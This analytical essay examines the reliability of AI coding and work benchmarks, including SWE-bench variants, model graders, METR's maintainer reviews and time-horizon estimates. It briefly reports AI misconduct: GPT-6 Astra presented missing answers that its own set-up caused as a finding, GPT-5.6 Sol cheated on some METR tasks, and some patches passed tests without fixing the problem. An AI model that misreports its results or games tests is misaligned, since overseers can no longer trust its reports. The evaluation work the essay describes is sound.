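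Even in the best case, the model passed 587 − 512 = 75 of the broken tasks, so a broken task isn't necessarily impossible. The tests may be too lenient, the model may happen to make the same choice as the original developer, or it may remember or look up the fix.

Where the model's real pass rate falls within the range depends on which faults are most common. OpenAI's engineers found that low-coverage tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while its agent review found 4.1%. If the faults in the rest of the roughly 30% of tasks that were flawed mostly made correct patches fail, the real pass rate was probably above 80.3%. The LessWrong audit suggests a lower rate, because the fault it found most often was lenient tests.

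Repairing the tasks and running models again gives better evidence. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. In 403 of those 480 tasks, the main fault was of a kind that makes correct work fail, and in 56 it was of a kind that makes a task too easy. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac, including one whose name it couldn't read. The agent was supposed to use the folder's name instead, which gave "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task. After the makers added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

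The eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that the older score of 80.3% understated what models could do on sound tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the eleven models are newer than the one that scored 80.3%, and clearer instructions make some tasks easier. The models may also have seen the original fixes in training, since the fixes are older than the models. Maintainers might also reject a patch that passes the tests, which is the subject of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

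### Two benchmarks with different winners

Two newer benchmarks, DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench, avoid some of these faults, but in the summer of 2026 people used them to support opposite conclusions. DeepSWE came out in May, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 70%, sixteen points ahead of any competitor. Senior SWE-Bench came out later, and in July Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.5.

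The start-up Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, so no public fix exists for a model to remember. According to Epoch AI, the tasks involve 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, and each agent attempts every task four times. Epoch AI also says that hand-written programs check what the finished code does rather than how the agent wrote it.

Snorkel AI developed Senior SWE-Bench with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks based on real changes to 12 projects, and half of the tasks are secret. The instructions resemble a message from a colleague. One sample is 549 characters long, compared with 5,888 for a sample from SWE-Bench Pro. The main score, the "tasteful solve rate", counts only solutions that work and also meet requirements on code quality, length and fit with the project's conventions.

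In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the engineer Dan Luu examined why the two rankings disagreed and concluded that neither is a good guide to how well coding agents work in general. He objects first to the choice of tasks. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE by 67% to 54%, doing better on 57 tasks, worse on 22, and tying on 34. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about once in 10,000 times. But the result was of no use to Luu, who mostly uses agents for programs in the language Rust. Only four of the 79 tasks that separated the models were in Rust, and just one looked vaguely like anything he had done in the past year.

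Luu also points out that the July version of Senior SWE-Bench ran each model once per task. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 25.0% to 24.4%, a gap of less than one task on the 100-task benchmark.

Cut-off rules add to the noise. A solution fails the length requirement if it is at least twice as long as the expert's. On one task the expert changed 61 lines and the model GLM-5.2 changed 121, so one more line would have made it fail. On another, the expert replaced one line, which counts as two changes, so a solution could have at most three. Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same correction but failed because it spread the correction over four lines to make it easier to read. A rule that took off a little credit for each extra line would have given the two solutions nearly the same score.

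Snorkel AI has since changed its method. On 30 July, Ehrenberg (2026) announced in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that each model would get three runs and that a panel of models would judge quality. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was at 34.7% on the leaderboard and Opus 4.8 was at 30.5%, the reverse of their July order.

The November leaderboard also has a "basic solve rate", which leaves out the quality requirements and covers only whether the solution works. It goes a long way towards explaining the disagreement with DeepSWE:

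| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67% | 54% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, correctness only | 52.6% | 44.2% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, all requirements | 29.5% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.5 scores higher on correctness in both benchmarks. Opus 4.8 catches up only when the score includes code quality, and it finishes one point ahead. The last row matters to the billing team if its engineers will maintain the program for years, but a one-point lead is no reason to choose either model.

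### When a model does the grading

Senior SWE-Bench relies on model graders because its instructions leave many details open. Suppose a task asks for a way to run jobs in several stages. One agent's code might look for the stages in a folder called "steps" and another's in a folder called "phases". Unless the instructions specify the name, a test written beforehand has to assume one, which is how the pylint task went wrong.

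For new features, Snorkel AI has another agent read the submitted patch and write tests to suit it, following an expert's recipe. These tests then run as ordinary programs. To check the method, Snorkel AI tries it three times on the expert's solution, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty one, which must fail every time. Model judges assess code quality by comparing the patch with the expert's. According to Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), the pass mark is lenient, equivalent to anything above a D on an A-to-F scale.

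Even with a lenient pass mark, some solutions are borderline. Luu had the July version's grader, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, judge the same solutions ten more times, and 23% of the new verdicts on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one. The main cause was the grader's judgement of quality relative to the expert's solution, which changed in 32% of cases, while the score on each task's own checklist changed in only 3%. When Luu used GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader instead, fewer than half as many solutions passed.

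Errors like these can hide real differences. If a grader gives the wrong verdict a share e of the time, in both directions, a model whose true pass rate is q gets a recorded rate of

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

If the grader's error rate e is 20%, which is Luu's rough estimate, true rates of 40% and 30% are recorded as 44% and 38%, so the ten-point gap shrinks to six. This assumes the grader is wrong equally often in both directions, which is seldom true of real graders. A grader that prefers one model's style can also show a gap where there is none.

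Snorkel AI now averages the scores of two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Luu's 23% applies to the single-judge version, and the panel should be steadier. But adding a judge doesn't always help. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of the tasks that people and agents had found sound, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4%. Requiring both to agree gave the same 4% as Claude alone. Aggarwal and Hu knew which judge was better only because they had 206 tasks with known answers. A team that wants a model to grade its agent's fixes needs a similar set, such as a few dozen old fixes that its engineers have already judged.

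### Code that nobody has published

All the tasks so far come from open-source projects, and models may have been trained on that code. The billing program's code is private. Scale Labs found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 17.8% on a set from private codebases, though the private tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

The Real-SWE benchmark uses only private code, from working programs that Specific Labs licensed from companies. Specific Labs published the results in September in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). In one task, invoices are going out without tax, and the agent has to fix this before billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. If the tax service refuses an address, the program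 must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent gets all of this in one dense paragraph and has to work out the rest from the code.

Scores are far lower than on SWE-Bench Pro V2:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Senior SWE-Bench, all requirements | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 36.8% | 33.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 20.2% | 18.8% |
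| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 34.7% | 16.2% |

The harnesses and effort settings vary between columns, so small differences in scores from one column to another mean little, but the drop from the first column to the others is too large to be explained this way. Four models score within four points of each other on clearly specified public tasks, but their scores are much further apart on vaguer tasks, most of which all four fail.

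Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and running each model eight times on every task doesn't make up for that. A score of 38.8% on ten tasks has a standard error of up to about 15 points, so the 95% range could reach about 30 points either way, and the ranking of the top few models is close to meaningless. Specific Labs also chose the companies, wrote the grading and published the results. Its rule allows tests to require only behaviour that the instructions state or that an agent could reasonably discover. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks often failed that standard, and outsiders can't check whether Real-SWE's meet it while the code stays private. Low scores might reflect difficult tasks, unfamiliar code or unfair tests. The billing team can conclude from Real-SWE that a high public score may not carry over to its own program, but it can't estimate how far its own results would fall.

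### Audit trails

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail, which would make such checks possible. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part.

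Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or who had vetted them. A buyer can only note that the score was higher than the previous model's 68.5%.

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro would fall short of the proposal too, because OpenAI published its findings without listing the broken tasks. This limited how much other researchers could use them. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro that leaves out only tasks with published evidence against them. Of the 113 tasks removed, 112 came from an independent public audit and one came from OpenAI's audit, which had found 200 or more broken tasks.

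Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, about ten working weeks for one person. That is little work given how many purchases rest on such scores, so the effort is a weak excuse for not checking. But a record of the checks doesn't make a benchmark relevant to a particular team. DeepSWE could document every task perfectly and still have almost nothing in common with Luu's work.

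### Where the scores remain useful

Faulty tasks distort an absolute score more than a comparison, because every model faces the same faults. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading gives a rough estimate of the difference. Counting the newly passing patches would add between 33 and 60 tasks, out of 500, to each of the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified, and would change the rank of 28 of them by up to ten places. But the largest gain is only 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, more than the smallest, so the correction could reverse a two-point lead but not a ten-point one.

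Scores also show differences among cheaper models more clearly than among the leading ones. Dan and colleagues argue that small differences at the top of SWE-Bench Pro V2 no longer show a difference in ability, since the best systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks. They also picked out 51 hard tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30. The two models tied on the other 591. The hard tasks were chosen partly because several kinds of model had failed them, so the scores on them don't estimate how often either model fails at ordinary work.

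Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the V2 tasks in one harness and 96.0% in another, but the second used half as many tokens, the units of text vendors usually charge for. A cost difference like that could matter more to the billing team than a point or two of accuracy.

A clean set of solvable tasks can also help a team detect problems in its set-up. If the billing team switches to a new harness and its agent starts failing tasks that every recent system solves, the cause is probably in the set-up, and the team can look for it before the agent works on any invoices.

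## Comparing automated scores with expert review of the same work

In an open-source project, the *maintainers* decide which changes to accept. They care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the next person will be able to read the code. A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified may therefore not be able to settle 60% of a real project's bug reports. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, checked this in March 2026 by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

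### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning toolkit), one on Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one on pytest (which runs tests). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

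The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had previously *merged*, or accepted into their main code. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason for any request, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being ready to merge.

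Two choices in the set-up favoured the agents. METR removed stray debugging files from the agents' patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although real projects usually require tests. The blinding was imperfect because maintainers might remember an old human patch or recognise a model's style. Maintainers also saw the same issue several times with different patches, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of either.

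### Why the human patches matter

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. A low acceptance rate for AI patches is therefore partly due to the reviewers. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

These figures count patches that failed the tests as rejected. The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7). The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

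The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 59% after the adjustment. METR describes the remaining 41% as roughly half of the passing patches.

### What dividing by the baseline assumes

Suppose a share q of the patches is truly acceptable, and a maintainer accepts an acceptable patch with probability s. If maintainers never accept a bad patch, then

share accepted = q × s, so q = share accepted ÷ s

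If all 47 human patches were acceptable, s is 68%. The calculation is only as reliable as that assumption and the assumption that s is the same for AI patches.

Some of the rejected human patches may have had real faults, or the projects' standards may have risen since the merge. If so, the division compares the model's patches with merged human work rather than correcting an error. That comparison is still useful, but the result can't be read as the share of patches that are acceptable. A model with 75% of its patches accepted would score 110%, meaning that its patches were accepted more often than the human ones.

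AI patches may also be borderline more often than human ones, and reviewers disagree most about borderline work. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to a mergeable change, and they put around 85% of them at 80% or further, so many of the rejections must have concerned final details. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Disagreement over final details can therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

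Maintainers also accept some bad patches, and the division ignores this. If they wrongly accept a share f of bad patches, the formula becomes

q = (share accepted − f) ÷ (s − f)

If reviewers accept 40% of passing patches, q is 59% when f is zero and 52% (0.30/0.58) when f is 10%. Ignoring wrong acceptances therefore makes the agents look somewhat better than they are.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 82%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty, so the size of the gap between tests and maintainers is less certain than the standard error of 2.7 suggests. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 30 with one of 82%. Its existence is not in doubt, because there would be no gap only if the maintainers were so strict that they accepted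 just 39% or so of good patches.

### Measuring disagreement between reviewers

The 68% figure compares today's maintainers' decisions with decisions made years ago. It doesn't show how often two current maintainers would agree, because METR randomly split the scikit-learn patches between its two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones.

A team with two reviewers can measure this directly, without old human patches. Suppose two engineers on the billing team separately judge the same 50 fixes. Each accepts 20, including 16 that both accept. Each engineer therefore accepted 16 of the 20 fixes the other accepted, which suggests that each accepts about 80% of acceptable fixes. If 20 fixes are about 80% of the acceptable ones, then about 25 of the 50 are acceptable, or 50%, compared with the 40% each engineer accepted.

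This calculation also assumes that the engineers never accept a bad fix and that their mistaken rejections are independent. If they share a dislike of some harmless habit, they will both reject the same good fixes, and the estimate will be too low. For important fixes, it is better to have the two discuss their disagreements, since one may have noticed a real fault.

Differences between reviewers, or between their projects, were large in METR's study:

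| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap between tests and maintainers | Yearly change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points | +21.4 points |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points | +23.7 points |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, and the difference is over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But pytest had only one reviewer. Pytest's tests may check less, its code may be harder to fit in with, or that maintainer may be strict, and the study can't separate these explanations. A team that has one senior engineer judge a trial has the same problem.

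### Why the maintainers sent patches back

Some requests for changes were about code quality, such as wordy code or departures from a project's standards. Others were more serious, because some patches fixed the reported problem but broke other code, and some passed the tests without fixing the problem at all.

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong when the tests cover only part of the problem. In a billing program, for example, a fix might correct the total for 29 February 2024, the date in the test, and leave 29 February 2028 wrong. A reviewer who reads the code can see that the fix mentions a specific year.

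The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model, and test scores show little of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't work. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate hardly rose. On many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 produced code that worked but wasn't good enough to merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4 and improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

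Code has to work whatever its purpose, but clumsy code is fine if the billing team wants a script to run once and throw away. The maintainers' verdicts are too harsh for that use.

The tests could also fail patches that a maintainer would accept. METR checked for this using 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch that the tests had rejected on just one issue. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. Aggarwal and Hu, who looked at the whole benchmark, suspected overly strict tests on 23% of tasks. Even if maintainers would accept 19% of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would still be about 12 points.

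### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates did. If that continued, test scores would increasingly overstate how useful new models are. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and when the sample includes only models that held the record when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores and caught up with them. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, and five models are too few to support a forecast.

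### First drafts and finished work

The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, but they could not reject it outright. In ordinary work, the developer revises the patch after a request for changes, and the project often merges it a few days later. The agents in METR's study had no chance to revise, while most human developers get feedback before their work is merged. The study therefore compares the agents' first drafts with human work in its final form. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that about half of the passing patches would never get merged, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

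METR thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Better prompting seems likely to help with style, since a harness can include a project's conventions in the agent's instructions. It is less obvious that it would help with fixes that didn't work, because an agent that has passed the tests it can see may get no signal that the fix is still wrong.

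The reviews also lacked the automatic check results that maintainers normally see. Projects usually run these checks, which cover tests and formatting, on every proposed change. METR couldn't run them on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The lack of checks may have made some maintainers more cautious and caused others to miss faults. The human patches were also reviewed without the checks, so comparing against that baseline should correct for part of the effect.

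The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so cutting a current model's test score by 41% would not be justified. Some evidence suggests that a gap remains. On Senior SWE-Bench's November 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 met all the requirements on 56% of the tasks where its code worked, and Opus 4.8 did so on 69%. However, that benchmark uses AI models as judges instead of maintainers.

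The tasks in the study were also small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) used 18 much harder tasks, for which the human patches averaged over 500 lines. It tested a single model, and METR's own staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, reviewed the patches. The faults they found included poor formatting and general code quality, and METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how agents do in practice. Both studies suggest that automatic scores are too high, but their reviewers and tasks differ too much to show whether the error grows with the size of the task.

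### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Code can be scored with tests, but much office work has no automatic grader, so someone who knows the job has to score the result. Epoch AI has reviewed AI attempts at its own staff's work this way since February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to AI. The AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

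In October, Epoch AI reported a larger test (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

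Epoch AI graded the results with a *rubric*, a list of what the finished work has to get right, based on what it expects from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each.

They add that all of these tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. A manager who read only the write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1's worst-looking fault was easier to spot. The model had many examples of Epoch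 AI's graphics to follow, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer given the same task made a simple one.

The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. The rubric scores may also overstate their ability, because some items are easier than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

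The test may understate the models' ability in other ways. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once a model masters them, the remaining ones will always make models look unready. Using 100% as the standard also assumes that an employee's work would meet every item on the list. Maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, so an employee might well score below 100% too. The gap between a score of 65% and a typical employee's score may therefore be less than 35 points.

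With only 11 tasks, the standard error of a 65% score could be as high as 14 points, so the tie between the two leaders is weak evidence about which is better.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. Later in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard for employees, including the two that lead the index.

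The highest general score available was therefore not enough to predict acceptable work at this one organisation. But a verdict of "not good enough" doesn't show how much correction the work needs. A model that improves from needing a day of corrections to needing ten minutes still fails, even though it has become far more useful.

### Partial credit and acceptance

A model could score 65% on a rubric by doing 65% of its tasks perfectly and the rest not at all, or by completing about two thirds of every task. A team could make good use of the first kind of model if it knew which tasks the model could do. The second kind would leave something to fix in every piece of work. The leading models in Epoch AI's October test were much closer to the second kind.

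When a task has many requirements, a model can earn high partial credit but rarely meet all of them. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only about 4% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports this pattern on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects that each involve weeks of work and thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

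Meeting every requirement is a stricter standard than most clients apply, because a missing label counts as a failure just as a wrong total does. The Remote Labor Index measures more directly whether the work is acceptable. Human judges compare an AI's result on a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing, a video or a web application, with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Some of that increase comes from a better harness rather than the model.

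The billing team should therefore check whether any published percentage counts whole tasks or parts of tasks. If each fix has ten requirements and the agent meets 90% of them on average, nine in ten fixes might be perfect while the rest meet no requirements, or all forty fixes in a month might have one thing wrong.

### When the ranking survives

Dividing by a baseline can't change the order of two models that the same people reviewed, because it divides both results by the same number. A team therefore doesn't need to know how strict its reviewers are to choose between two agents, but it does need that figure to judge how good the chosen agent is.

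However, an agent that passes more tests can still have fewer fixes accepted by reviewers. A model's acceptance rate is the share of its fixes that pass the tests, multiplied by the share of those passing fixes that reviewers accept. Suppose one agent passes the billing team's tests on 32 of 40 reports and another on 28. If the engineers accept half of the first agent's passing fixes and 60% of the second's, the first has 16 accepted fixes and the second has about 17. The first agent's lead disappears once the engineers accept the second's passing fixes about 14% more often than the first's (32/28 ≈ 1.14).

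The models in METR's study show both outcomes. METR converted its results into time horizons, once with the tests as the grader and once with the maintainers:

| Model | Issues passed, of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
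| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties with the oldest model on the maintainers' decisions, which fits their low opinion of its code quality. The times are approximate because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks. The order in the middle of the last column could easily be due to chance.

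The rankings are more reliable where the score differences are large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30, so their order would reverse only if maintainers accepted the older model's passing patches at more than twice the rate of the newer model's. GPT-5 was one issue ahead of Claude Opus 4, and almost any difference in the quality of their patches could reverse that order. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores separate models of different generations better than they separate closely matched models.

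Two closely matched models can also rank differently on different types of work, even without human reviewers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The two tied on Epoch AI's office tasks in October. A billing team choosing between them would learn more from the software score than from the general one, but it couldn't tell from a three-point gap which model's fixes its engineers would rather accept.

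## Reading results on tasks that would take a person days or weeks

Suppose the billing team wants an agent to add a second country's tax rules to the program, which would take one of its engineers two weeks. METR measures agents on long tasks and reports the results as time horizons. By November 2026, the best models had reached a time horizon of about a working week. An agent fails about half of the tasks at its 50% time horizon, so this result doesn't mean the team can hand over every task that takes a person less than a week.

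### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that both people and agents can attempt. It introduced a set of 228 tasks in January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each has full instructions and an automatic grader.

To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

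The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, which GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tasks. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. α sets the height of the curve, which is higher for a more able agent, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the α and β that fit the runs best. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even. At that length both sides of the equation are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

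METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures determine the whole curve. Going from 137 minutes to 25 minutes halves the task length about 2.45 times and raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. Each halving therefore multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.76.

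A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of short tasks doesn't count as one long task, so forty bug reports that would each take a person an hour are forty one-hour tasks.

The human times also come from people who were new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who has maintained the billing program for years would be faster, so the tax job that takes the team two weeks might count as a month or more on METR's scale.

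### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of success on long tasks assumes that an agent has the same small chance, q, of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. To finish a task of t minutes, it has to get through every one of them, so its chance of success is (1 − q)^t. If h is the 50% horizon, then (1 − q)^h = 1/2, which gives 1 − q = 2^(−1/h) and

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

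Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. An agent succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and 71% of the time on tasks half as long as that horizon. For an 80% chance of success, t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one. For 99%, t is only 0.0145h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

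GPT-5 provides a test of the model. A 50% horizon of 137 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The two curves compare as follows:

| Time a person needs | Success with a constant chance of failure | Success on METR's curve for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 7% | 25% |

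The simple model overestimates an agent's success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the measured figures. Suppose the chance of failure is constant within each task, but the agent's 50% horizon is 36 minutes on half of the tasks and 22 hours on the other half. Averaging the two halves gives 50% success at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, though many other mixtures would also fit. The 80% horizon is about 11 minutes for the hard half and 7 hours for the easy half, so a team that handed over only tasks of up to 25 minutes would rely on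 the agent too much for hard tasks and too little for easy ones. The team couldn't tell from the overall horizon alone which tasks belong to which half.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is a rough extrapolation, but even the optimistic simple model gives only two minutes.

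### Better curves

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used METR's data on 26 models and let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f is the same for every model, but its slope can vary. It was found to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for an agent than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

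GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in a range where the success rate barely changes with task length, so a small error in the estimated success rate causes a large error in the horizon. This may explain some of the gap between the predicted 44 minutes and the measured 25. The test is therefore evidence against the constant-failure model, but it isn't conclusive.

A second model by Nguyen and Fithian gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of a task to have the same result. In METR's data, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, with success probabilities taken from the standard curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks.

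Nguyen and Fithian fitted each statistical model to four fifths of the task families at a time and used it to predict results on the rest. Both new models did better than the standard approach on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement was for older, weaker AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether f stays straight for tasks longer than those in the data. The longest of those take about 30 hours, much less than the two-week tax job.

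### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March, reports Claude Opus 4.6's results on 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

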